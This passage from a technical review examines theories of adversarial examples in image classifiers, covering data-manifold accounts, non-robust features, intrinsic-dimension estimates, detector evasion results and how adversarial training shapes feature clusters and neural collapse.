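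Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of the animals, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak distinguishes the two in these cases. In the mathematical version, each class fills a box that is wide in the on-manifold directions and narrow in the off-manifold ones. The boxes overlap only in the on-manifold directions, so a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly only by using the off-manifold directions.

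Gradient descent learns these directions slowly. Near a minimum with curvature λ, one step of size α multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ. The largest curvature limits the step size to about $1/\lambda_\parallel$, so in the off-manifold direction each step leaves a fraction

$$1-\frac{\lambda_\perp}{\lambda_\parallel}$$

of the error. Haldar and colleagues link the curvatures to the variances $\sigma_\parallel^2$ and $\sigma_\perp^2$ and conclude that off-manifold learning takes on the order of $(\sigma_\parallel/\sigma_\perp)^2$ steps. If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 100, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps.

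This is hard to see from the loss, which falls quickly to roughly ν log 2, where ν measures how much the classes overlap on-manifold and log 2 is the loss of a coin-flip guess on the overlapping images. If ν is small, the network looks finished at that point, but further progress is slow and the boundary still lies too close to some of the data. Without overlap, the high-variance directions are enough to separate the classes, and the theory predicts no such vulnerability.

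The link from variance to curvature holds only if the gap between the classes is small compared with the on-manifold spread, because curvature depends on a coordinate's mean square, which includes that gap as well as the spread within each class. If the gap were large, as with a beak that is clearly present or absent, gradient descent would learn the coordinate quickly. The gap must also be more than twice the attack budget, because otherwise no classifier could protect images from different classes whose perturbation ranges overlap.

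Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clean images long after the training loss was almost zero. Clean accuracy stayed flat while accuracy under PGD kept rising. PGD accuracy rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which adapts its steps to the curvature. After 1,000 epochs with that optimiser, it was about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, at a budget of 0.3. They cite 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network. On CIFAR-10, up to 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60% at 8/255. PGD accuracy did not improve in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

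The CIFAR-10 figure calls for caution because it exceeds the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached with adversarial training. Training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the scores long after the network classifies every training image correctly, and Croce and Hein found that very large scores can make PGD fail. Repeating the test with rescaled scores or with AutoAttack would show whether the network is robust or PGD failed for this reason. Until then, these experiments support the theory only weakly.

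### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The main objection to these theories is that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, studied adversarial examples both on and off it. They built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating each letter, so they knew the manifold exactly. When they projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto it, they almost always recovered the original image. The attacks had moved the images off the manifold almost perpendicularly, as random noise would.

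The on-manifold attacks perturbed an image's transformation parameters, or its latent code in a generative model where the manifold was unknown, instead of its pixels. These changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8, and were considerably harder to find. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of these attacks fell together with the test error, while that of pixel attacks barely changed.

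Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more data corrects, and that off-manifold examples are a separate problem. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues similarly report, in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness, while training on on-manifold examples improves generalisation. An earlier experiment found on-manifold adversarial examples on two concentric spheres, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the spheres had too few training points. They found adversarial examples even where a network classified the whole manifold correctly.

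Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) make a stronger form of the objection in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They claim that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones against both standard and adversarially trained networks. Their first attack perturbs the latent code of a generative model. The table gives accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

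| Dataset | Standard network, pixel PGD | Standard network, generative PGD | Adversarially trained, pixel PGD | Adversarially trained, generative PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Against standard networks, the generative attack is stronger only on CIFAR-10. It is much stronger against adversarially trained networks, but it has no limit on how much it changes the pixels, so its changes are far outside anything in those networks' training.

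The second attack fixes this by using the same pixel budget and restricting the perturbation to chosen directions. Xiao and colleagues tested it on a standard CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy fell to 5.27% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions, to 12% with only the 500 of highest variance, and to 22% with only the 500 of lowest variance, so either restricted set is enough for a strong attack. But if CIFAR-10 images form a set of 9 to 32 dimensions, almost every point in a 500-dimensional flat space is off the manifold. The experiment therefore compares high- and low-variance directions but doesn't show that the attacked images are natural ones.

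The order of the two figures also fits poorly with their theory. In their Gaussian model, the ideal classifier weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, which makes it most vulnerable along the low-variance directions. Slow convergence could explain the difference, since a network that has not finished learning the low-variance weights is less sensitive in those directions. But the smallest successful attack on a linear classifier follows its weights, so this explanation implies that attacks favor the high-variance directions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks work by leaving the manifold.

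*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) accepts the objection and considers the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to each class instead of the dimension of the data.

### Non-robust input patterns

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* presents the main rival theory, which attributes vulnerability to non-robust patterns in the images rather than to distance from the manifold. Formally, a pattern is a function of the image that correlates with the correct label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation and non-robust otherwise. A network trained for accuracy uses both kinds, so an attacker only has to change the non-robust ones.

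Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the central experiment on CIFAR-10. They adversarially perturbed each training image towards a random class, relabelled it with that class and trained a new network on the relabelled images. Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the target class that also holds for natural images.

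Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. The attack shifts the images of each class off the manifold in a consistent direction. The new network's boundary first follows the shifted images closely, then bends back in dimples and ends near the original boundary. They regard the two accounts as compatible and take non-robust patterns to correspond roughly to off-manifold directions.

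Some attacks fit neither description of a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues call an attack a bug if it exploits a quirk of one particular network. To identify bugs, they trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights. They classify an attack as a bug if it hardly changes these networks' predictions, and as using a shared pattern if it changes their average prediction about as much as swapping in a real image of the other class would.

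The mix depends on the attack budget. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 changed the four networks' predictions by less than a tenth of that reference amount. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. In an adversarially trained network, it was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Bugs are also fragile. Among attacked images designed not to transfer, random flips, crops and colour changes returned 85.7% to their original label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary attacked images kept the target label. Training on relabelled bugs gave only 11.3% accuracy on real test images.

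The four networks share an architecture and a training method, so the test would misclassify a weakness common to that design as a pattern in the data. The relabelling experiment makes it unlikely that such a weakness accounts for most of the transfer.

### From the manifold to the feature vectors

None of this determines where attacked features go. Take ten classes whose clean features sit at the means $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$, and give every image one extra coordinate v, which is zero for all natural images. An attack raises v to 1 and changes nothing else, so it leaves the manifold at exactly 90 degrees. Three feature maps are possible, among many others:

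- $h = \mu_c$ for every v. The attack has no effect.
- $h = (1-v)\,\mu_c + v\,\mu_{c+1}$, with class 10 moving to class 1. Every feature vector leaps to the next cluster.
- $h = (1-v)\,\mu_c + v\,q$, with one fixed point q for all classes. Every feature vector lands at q, a complete shared-region collapse.

All three maps give identical features on every natural image, so we can't determine which one applies just from knowing that an attack leaves the manifold.

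*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, move feature vectors into directions that clean ones rarely use. This doesn't establish crowding, because vectors that scatter widely could do this as easily as vectors that gather in one place. The paper's formula for the best attack does imply some contraction. It turns a clean vector z into $\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z$, where Σ is the covariance of clean vectors and λ is positive, which shrinks every component, especially those in which clean vectors vary most. But the reported measurement concerns directions, not the distances between attacked vectors.

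The manifold theories mostly don't predict where attacked inputs land in feature space. The codimension argument concerns the labels of points in pixel space, and many different feature maps could produce the same labels. In the dimpled manifold model, an attacked image lies just across a decision boundary. For more than two classes, Shamir and colleagues expect the boundaries between different pairs of classes to have roughly perpendicular "up" directions. Attacks towards different classes should then move an image in different directions, which gives no reason to expect attacked images to end up in the same region.

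The convergence theory implies neither collapse nor leaping, at least in the two-layer linear network that Haldar and colleagues analyse. They keep the columns of the first layer perpendicular and of length 1, so that layer preserves all distances. A small perturbation of the image therefore moves the feature vector by the same amount, and the prediction changes only because the boundary was already close. The theory also implies that long training should bring robustness, but the networks that Su and colleagues trained long enough to reach neural collapse remained vulnerable. Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNets, may explain this in their ResNet18.

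Only the theory of non-robust patterns clearly favours leaping. If an attack adds the same evidence that the network uses to recognise real cats, the attacked features should resemble those of real cats. Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment showing that this is possible. They altered an image until its penultimate-layer features matched those of an image from another class, though it still looked like the original to a person. A network trained on such images, labelled with the class they matched, reached 81.5% accuracy on ordinary test images.

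Their figures also fit the measured feature positions. At 8/255, the budget at which Su and colleagues found features near wrong class means, almost every successful attack on a standard network uses shared patterns. Bugs, which are common only at small budgets, contain no evidence for the target class, so there is no reason to expect them to move features into its cluster. The features may instead stop in the gap between clusters, as those of minimal attacks did in the networks of Pócoš and colleagues.

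## Estimates of dimension: are adversarial regions narrow or wide?

The manifold theories do not specify how much space attacked inputs and their features occupy. A "narrow" region can be small or low-dimensional. It can be long but one-dimensional, like a wire, or tiny but three-dimensional, like a grain of dust. Shared-region collapse concerns size because it requires the attacked features of many classes to lie close together. Most published measurements are of dimension, and some use pixels rather than features.

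### Local intrinsic dimension

The local intrinsic dimension at a point describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it. If points fill an m-dimensional space evenly, doubling the radius takes in $2^m$ times as many of them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, write F(r) for the probability that a data point lies within distance r. The dimension is the limit, as r shrinks to zero, of

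$$\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals m when F(r) is proportional to $r^m$. With real data, they estimate it from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the estimated dimension is minus one divided by that average, or 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.7, 3.9 and 4, the estimate is 15. In high dimensions, most of the volume around a point lies far from it, so even the nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither estimate, because the estimates depend only on the ratios between distances, so local intrinsic dimension gives no information about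 a region's size.

Ma and colleagues expected a higher dimension around attacked images, reasoning that an attack moves an image off its own class's manifold to a place where its neighbours come from more than one manifold. They estimated the dimension in every layer of small convolutional networks, using 20 or 30 neighbours from batches of 100 clean images. The estimates were higher for attacked images than for clean or noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, the difference appeared only in the last, fully connected layers and was clearest in the final class probabilities.

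These numbers don't measure the region that attacked features occupy, because all the neighbours are clean images. Suppose an attacked feature vector lies on the same line as its four clean neighbours, at distances of 9.6, 9.8, 10 and 10.2 from them. The points are one-dimensional, but the estimate is 33. If an attack sent every image to this one spot, each attacked image would have the same high estimate. A high local dimension estimate is therefore compatible with attacked features collapsing completely into one region or scattering widely.

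### The detector and the attacks that evaded it

Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the dimension estimates from all layers to distinguish attacked images from clean and noisy ones. They measured the probability that it ranks a random attacked image above a random unattacked one; guessing would score 50%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, it scored 98.94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.77% for the best earlier method they tested. A detector trained only on one-step attacks still scored 93.32% against Carlini–Wagner.

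They also tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty for high local dimension to the attack. The attack failed on at least 95.7% of images in each of three datasets. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the failure to the optimisation. The gradient moves an image based on its current nearest neighbours, which may change as the image moves.

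Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without the penalty. They made attacked images that the network misclassified with high confidence, without taking the detector into account. With changes limited to 0.015, these images reduced the network's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The team asked whether high local dimension is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

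In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether retraining the detector would help. They varied the Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter κ, which sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed every other score, and trained a separate detector for each value. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacks detected fell from 89.17% at κ = 0 to 65.35% at κ = 10 and 40.38% at κ = 40. A single detector trained on all the values together caught less than 45% of attacks at every value. Even at κ = 0, a detector trained on a related attack that favours a small ℓ1 norm caught only 42.92% of that attack's images in one version and 64.71% in another.

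Cluster leaping could explain the effect of κ. At κ = 0 the attack stops at the decision boundary, with the probability split between two classes. The point then lies between two tight groups of clean images, all at similar distances from it, which inflates the dimension estimate. A larger κ moves the point into the wrong class's cluster, where its surroundings look normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues' detector scored 99.78% against an attack that continued for 50 steps, well past the boundary. The detector may have succeeded there because the attack overshot the cluster.

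### Perceptual manifolds

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, moves the question to pixel space and argues that the relevant regions are enormous. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to c:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > p_0\},$$

with $p_0$ = 0.9 for the CIFAR-10 networks. To sample from this set, the researchers start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of class c. After each step they clip the pixels back to the range from 0 to 1, and they stop when the probability passes the threshold.

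They estimate dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 10 for ten equal variances and about 1.2 for two variances of 9 and 1. The two-nearest-neighbour method instead uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its second and first neighbours. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds μ for a share $\mu^{-d}$ of the samples. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far as the first for half the samples on a line, but for about one in a million in 20 dimensions. The method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large.

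The table shows participation ratios. CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as matching a text such as "a photo of a cat" if CLIP's similarity score for the pair was at least 0.6.

| Network | Input values | Robust accuracy | Perceptual manifold | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0% | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Robust network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | about 10 |
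| More robust network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 71.07% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | 0% | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | not measured | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | not measured | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The three classes listed for the network with 71.07% robust accuracy have some of its lowest participation ratios. Averaged over classes, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still have a participation ratio of about 250. The two-nearest-neighbour method gives dimension estimates of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones and about 20 for natural images.

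Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although none had been trained to lower the ratio. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Samples from standard networks looked like static. Some samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as deer, dogs or horses, but only for the classes with the lowest dimension. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their perceptual manifolds are as low-dimensional as people's.

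### What the participation ratio measures

A perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions of the input space, in both standard and robust networks. If the probability of "cat" is 0.95 for some image and changes continuously with the pixels, it stays above 0.9 for every sufficiently small change, so the manifold extends in every direction around that image. The same is true for people, who still see a cat in a photograph with a little noise. The figure of 10 is for natural photographs, a much smaller set than all the pictures people would accept as cats.

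The participation ratio instead describes how the samples spread, and this depends on the noise they started from. A million samples of pure noise in D dimensions have a participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1+D/10^6},$$

which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The standard networks' figures, also from a million samples, are almost the same. Their samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise too. The gradient evidently moved them so little that the estimate mostly reflects their starting points.

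This is still striking, because it means that almost any noise image is close to one that a standard network confidently classifies as a cat. But it weakens the case for treating the correlation between dimension and distance as separate confirmation, as Salvatore and colleagues do. They measured the squared distance from the starting noise to the sample, which was near zero for the highest participation ratios and about 600 for the lowest. When samples barely move, that alone explains both the short distance and the high participation ratio.

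The threshold also favours the robust networks. They typically give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60 to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more, so a 90% threshold is much stricter for the robust ones. Multiplying all ten scores by 1.6 would raise a confidence of 65% to about 91% if the other classes were tied. This would enlarge the perceptual manifold without changing any prediction or the true robust accuracy. Repeating the comparison with thresholds matched to each network's confidence on real photographs would show how much of the correlation remains. For CLIP, the threshold of 0.6 excludes most real photographs, which score about 0.3. A string of gibberish letters also gave the same dimension as a real description.

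The recognisable samples show that some robust networks respond to shapes people also recognise, but not that the networks sort pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. The paper concludes that robustness alone doesn't guarantee human-aligned categories.

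### From dimension to closeness

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image, which would explain why a small perturbation is enough. They work this out for a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of images. The difference between a random image and the ellipsoid's centre has a mean square of 1/6 in each direction. In the D − d directions perpendicular to the ellipsoid, all of this counts as distance. In the remaining directions the difference has a length of about $\sqrt{d/6}$, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's typical radius R counts. The expected squared distance is therefore approximately

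$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2.$$

With D = 3,072, they put it at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, which is still too far for the usual attack. A budget of 8/255 on each of 3,072 values allows a perturbation with a length of at most 1.7. Distance in this model also depends on the ellipsoid's size. The researchers chose radii between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid would have about the volume they estimated for a standard network's perceptual manifold. With a radius of 1, it would be at a squared distance of about 468, hardly closer than a low-dimensional one.

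The real networks give better evidence of closeness than the ellipsoid does. The distance to the region for "truck" was slightly shorter from photographs than from noise, and the two distances varied across networks in nearly the same way. But dimension and robustness are only loosely related. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy has a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, barely below the standard network's average. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who found larger images easier to attack, leave open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry or network architecture.

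### Dimension from layer to layer

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues use dimension to explain why the effects of adversarial training vary by type of network. Image classifiers become much more robust but less accurate on clean images. Encoder language models such as BERT, which turn a text into a feature vector, gain less robustness and lose little or no accuracy. The 2024 version, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, reports typical robustness gains of 40% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a set of news articles.

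They estimated each layer's dimension with the two-nearest-neighbour method and divided it by the number of activations in the layer. A low ratio means that the data leave many directions unused, so a perturbation in that layer is more likely to leave the data manifold. The ratio was lowest in the early layers of three image classifiers and three text-generating decoder models, and in the last layer of the encoders BERT and RoBERTa. Attacked activations deviated most from the main directions of clean activations in roughly the same layers, with a few exceptions.

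Since training on off-manifold examples is supposed to give robustness, the account predicts that adversarial training works best when it perturbs the layer with the lowest ratio. Altinisik and colleagues tested this on BERT with Yelp reviews. Perturbing later layers made the model more robust to word-substitution attacks, with similar accuracy on clean texts. Perturbing the last layer raised average accuracy under three such attacks from 8.0% to 75.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%. An established method that perturbs the first layer reached 10.6% under the same attacks.

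For image classifiers, the lowest layer is the first, so the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The dimension account therefore fits what was already known about images, but these experiments tested no new predictions from it for images.

In the BERT experiment, Altinisik and colleagues froze all the layers that produce the feature vector and trained only the part after it. Each text kept the same feature vector, so the robustness came from moving the decision boundary rather than from restoring clusters. Image classifiers under pixel attacks may behave differently from this text model under word substitution.

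Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension of the data can't increase from one layer to the next, so if a layer-by-layer estimate rises, the rise can't reflect the true dimension. Nearly all network layers stretch distances by at most some fixed factor L. All points within r/L of an input x therefore land within r of its image f(x), so the share of data within r of f(x) is at least the share within r/L of x. If the share near x shrinks like $r^d$ as r decreases, the share near f(x) can't shrink any faster, and the dimension there is at most d.

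Published estimates nevertheless rise in the early layers before they fall, and Schulte and Rügamer found increases even within single ImageNet classes. They conclude that nearest-neighbour estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms. Ma and colleagues' detector can still pick up a real difference in neighbour distances, but the dimensions needn't differ. Altinisik and colleagues' ratios can rise without contradicting the theorem, because convolutional layers become smaller with depth. But their explanation depends on the numerator being meaningful, which the theorem gives reason to doubt.

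### Vast in pixels, small in features

The perceptual manifold can reach almost every image and the region in the original hypothesis can still be narrow, because the manifold lies in input space and the region lies in feature space. A network that turns 3,072 input values into 512 features must send many images to the same feature vector. Where the feature map is smooth and has no sudden folds, the images that share one feature vector form a set of at least 2,560 dimensions.

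A one-feature classifier illustrates this. Let m be the average of an image's 3,072 values, and let the feature be 1000(m − 0.5), cut off at −1 and 1. The network predicts class A if the feature is positive and class B otherwise. Images with an average above 0.501 fill about 42% of the cube and extend in all 3,072 directions, but they all have a feature of exactly 1. An image with an average of 0.499 has a feature of −1, and adding 0.002 to every value, about half of one 8-bit step, changes the feature to 1. So this network has large class regions and tight clusters but almost no robustness, and attacks can move features from one cluster to the other.

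The size of the class region in pixel space therefore can't distinguish shared-region collapse from cluster leaping. Local intrinsic dimension can't either, because it ignores size and Ma and colleagues used it to compare attacked images only with clean ones. "Narrow" is still a plausible description only if it means that the attacked features of different images lie close together. The clearest candidate for this is the pathology encoder under one universal perturbation. For separate non-targeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, none of these dimension estimates is evidence against the finding that features move towards several different class means.

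## Features of adversarially trained networks

The loss in basic adversarial training measures only how well a network classifies attacked images. It has no term for distances between feature vectors, so any clusters that form are a by-product. This makes basic adversarial training a fairer test of whether robust training restores clusters than Meta Invariance Defense, which trains attacked features to match clean ones. Su and colleagues adversarially trained the same architectures on the same datasets as their standard networks, again for 400 epochs, and computed the same measures of neural collapse.

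### One simplex for clean and attacked training images

By the end of training, the networks classified every training image correctly, with and without a fresh PGD attack. The measures of neural collapse fell for both clean and attacked features. Attacked features were more spread out around their class averages than clean ones, while Gaussian noise made no visible difference.

Su and colleagues also measured the angle between each class's average clean feature vector and its average attacked one. The angle grew early in training and then fell to almost zero. They suggest that at first there are hardly any clusters for an attack to disrupt. The angle would then grow as clean clusters form and attacks start pushing features out of them, and shrink as the network learns to resist.

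Some of these results follow from the training procedure. In adversarial training the attacked images are the training data, so their neural collapse is the usual phenomenon on a different training set. The network never trains on the clean images, but the loss on a clean image can't exceed the worst loss within the perturbation budget, because zero perturbation is always allowed. If the clean and attacked averages both line up with the last layer's weights, they must also line up with each other, so their matching directions aren't an independent finding.

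Su and colleagues conclude that the two simplices are exactly the same, but the angles show only that they point the same way. Suppose an attack on a ten-class network moves equal shares of each class's feature vectors towards the nine rival class means. If each vector travels 40% of the way, its prediction doesn't change. The class averages keep their directions, but their length falls to 56% of the original. The measure of spread within classes would show the movement by rising from 0 to about 4.6. In the real networks that measure fell, which suggests that the attacked features stayed much closer to their original class means.

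The effect also depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Among networks trained with budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, those trained with larger budgets kept more of the simplex structure under attacks of 8/255.

In the earlier layers, the clusters tighten more gradually than in standard networks. Classifying attacked images by the nearest early-layer class mean was right about 40% of the time in standard networks and less often in adversarially trained ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, since each attack targeted a different network. An attack on a robust network may need to disturb the early layers more to have any effect.

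### Robustness without a simplex

The networks that Su and colleagues trained with TRADES had a different geometry. TRADES minimises the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for changed predictions:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image and x′ is the attacked image that makes the KL divergence as large as possible. Su and colleagues set β to 6.

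Adversarial training and TRADES can assign different losses to the same attacked prediction. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 under attack. The adversarial training loss is 0.51, whatever the network predicts for the clean image. The TRADES loss is 2.76 if the clean probability is 0.99, but only 0.49 if it is 0.7. TRADES therefore discourages high confidence on clean images until the network can resist the attack.

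Both terms of the TRADES loss eventually fell close to zero, but the features didn't collapse. The measure of within-class spread was roughly ten times as high as after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked features, and the class means didn't approach a simplex. Results were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under an ℓ2 budget. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that robust classification doesn't require neural collapse.

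Even ten times as much spread may be small. In the ten-class example, the measure is 0.025 if an attack moves each feature vector 5% of the way to a rival mean, and 0.25 if it moves each vector 14% of the way, still far from the boundary at 50%. The TRADES networks therefore show that a simplex is unnecessary, but their features may still form distinct, looser clusters.

Tight clusters of clean features aren't sufficient for robustness, since standard networks have them and still fail under attack. *CÆNL* (2026), which proposes a training method based on neural collapse, reaches the same conclusion and treats robustness as an empirical question separate from how compact the clean features are.

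In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey et al. find that networks dominated by a few neurons or directions have highly sensitive directions that an attacker can use, and that this weakness persists under adversarial training. Neural collapse also concentrates features, confining those of ten classes to nine directions, but whether this creates the same weakness is an open question.

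### Looser clusters on test images

Clean and attacked features share a simplex only on training images. On test images, Su and colleagues found that robustly trained networks were even further from neural collapse than standard ones. The features of attacked test images formed no simplex, and the networks classified fewer than 40% of these images correctly, compared with 100% of attacked training images.

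Errors on this scale would hide the simplex even if the clusters were tight. Suppose every attacked test feature sat exactly on a class mean, but 60% of each class was split equally among the means of the other classes. The average for each true class would then lie at a third of its normal distance from the global mean, and the measure of spread within classes would be 72. A fairer measurement would use only the images that the network still classifies correctly, to show whether their features lie close to their class mean or merely on the right side of the boundary.

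The difference between training and test images may also help explain why the maps by Li and colleagues show poorly formed clusters in adversarially trained networks. A network can map a memorised image near a corner of the simplex but a similar new image well away from it.

Greater robustness also did not always come with greater regularity. In the final stage of adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images rose somewhat while measures of simplex regularity got worse.

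### A smaller simplex

Most of the measures that Su and colleagues used depend on angles or on ratios of distances, so they can't detect a change in the simplex's overall size. In *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, Cao, Chen and Liu (2025) found that adversarial training shrinks the simplex, and that larger perturbation budgets shrink it more. They observed this "simplex compression" across a wide range of models and datasets and developed a theory to explain it.

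Shrinkage isn't an obvious consequence of training on attacked images. Take a simple model with two classes, in which r is the size of the features and also the gap between the right and wrong scores on a clean image. The worst perturbation removes a fraction q of that gap. If training also penalises large features, as weight decay does indirectly, it minimises

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(1-q)r}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}r^2.$$

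With λ = 0.1, the best size falls from 1.63 without an attack to 1.08 when q = 0.75. With λ = 0.001, it rises from 5.2 to 12.0. When the penalty is weak, training can enlarge the features to make up for what the attack removes, but a strong penalty outweighs the benefit of doing so. Since the features can shrink or grow even in this simple model, the measurements by Cao and colleagues are informative.

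Compression is hard to reconcile with the idea that robust training works by pushing classes apart, but it doesn't imply weaker protection. If adversarial training halves the distance between class means but reduces how far an attack can move the features by 90%, the classes are five times as far apart relative to that movement.

### Related classes lie closer together

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, found that similar classes group together. In a simplex, by contrast, the cat class is as far from the dog class as from the truck class.

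Bai and colleagues reduced each trained network to a linear one by removing its activation functions and batch normalisation and replacing max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, with averaging. The resulting network multiplies the image by a single matrix, which contains one vector of pixel weights per class. They then computed the cosine between every pair of these vectors.

In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the cosines were close to +1 between two animal classes or two vehicle classes, and close to −1 between an animal class and a vehicle class. This pattern was less clear in standard networks. It also appeared on STL-10, another set of ten animal and vehicle classes, and on selected classes from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

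The linear version only roughly approximates the original network. If the cat and dog vectors had a cosine of exactly +1, their scores could differ only through the vectors' lengths and any constants, which would separate the two classes poorly. To tell cats from dogs, the original network must rely heavily on the nonlinear parts that Bai and colleagues removed.

One of two further experiments that strengthen the finding used classifiers that were linear from the start, so nothing had to be removed. The adversarially trained classifier showed the same grouping. Its accuracy was 29.21% on clean images and 20.80% under PGD, compared with 39.53% and 4.36% for the classifier with standard training.

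In their other experiment, Bai and colleagues measured distances between class averages in the feature space of the original, nonlinear networks. They divided each distance by the largest distance from the same class, so every ratio would be 1 in a perfect simplex. Averages of related classes lay closer together than those of unrelated ones, and this pattern was clearer in robust networks than in standard networks.

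The conflict with the simplex may come from a difference in training time. Bai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs rather than 400, and class averages become evenly spaced only very late in training. A hierarchy could appear first and then fade as the network fits the last of its training images. Tracking one network's class averages throughout training, on both training and test images, would test this explanation.

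A plausible explanation for this grouping is that the coarse shapes and colours that survive a small perturbation separate animals from vehicles better than they separate cats from dogs. A network that can't rely on fragile details would then have to use patterns that several classes share.

### Patterns shared between classes

Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel can't distinguish between them, but it is evidence against "cat" or "ship". In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied how robust networks use such cross-class features. They were interested in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks during adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising.

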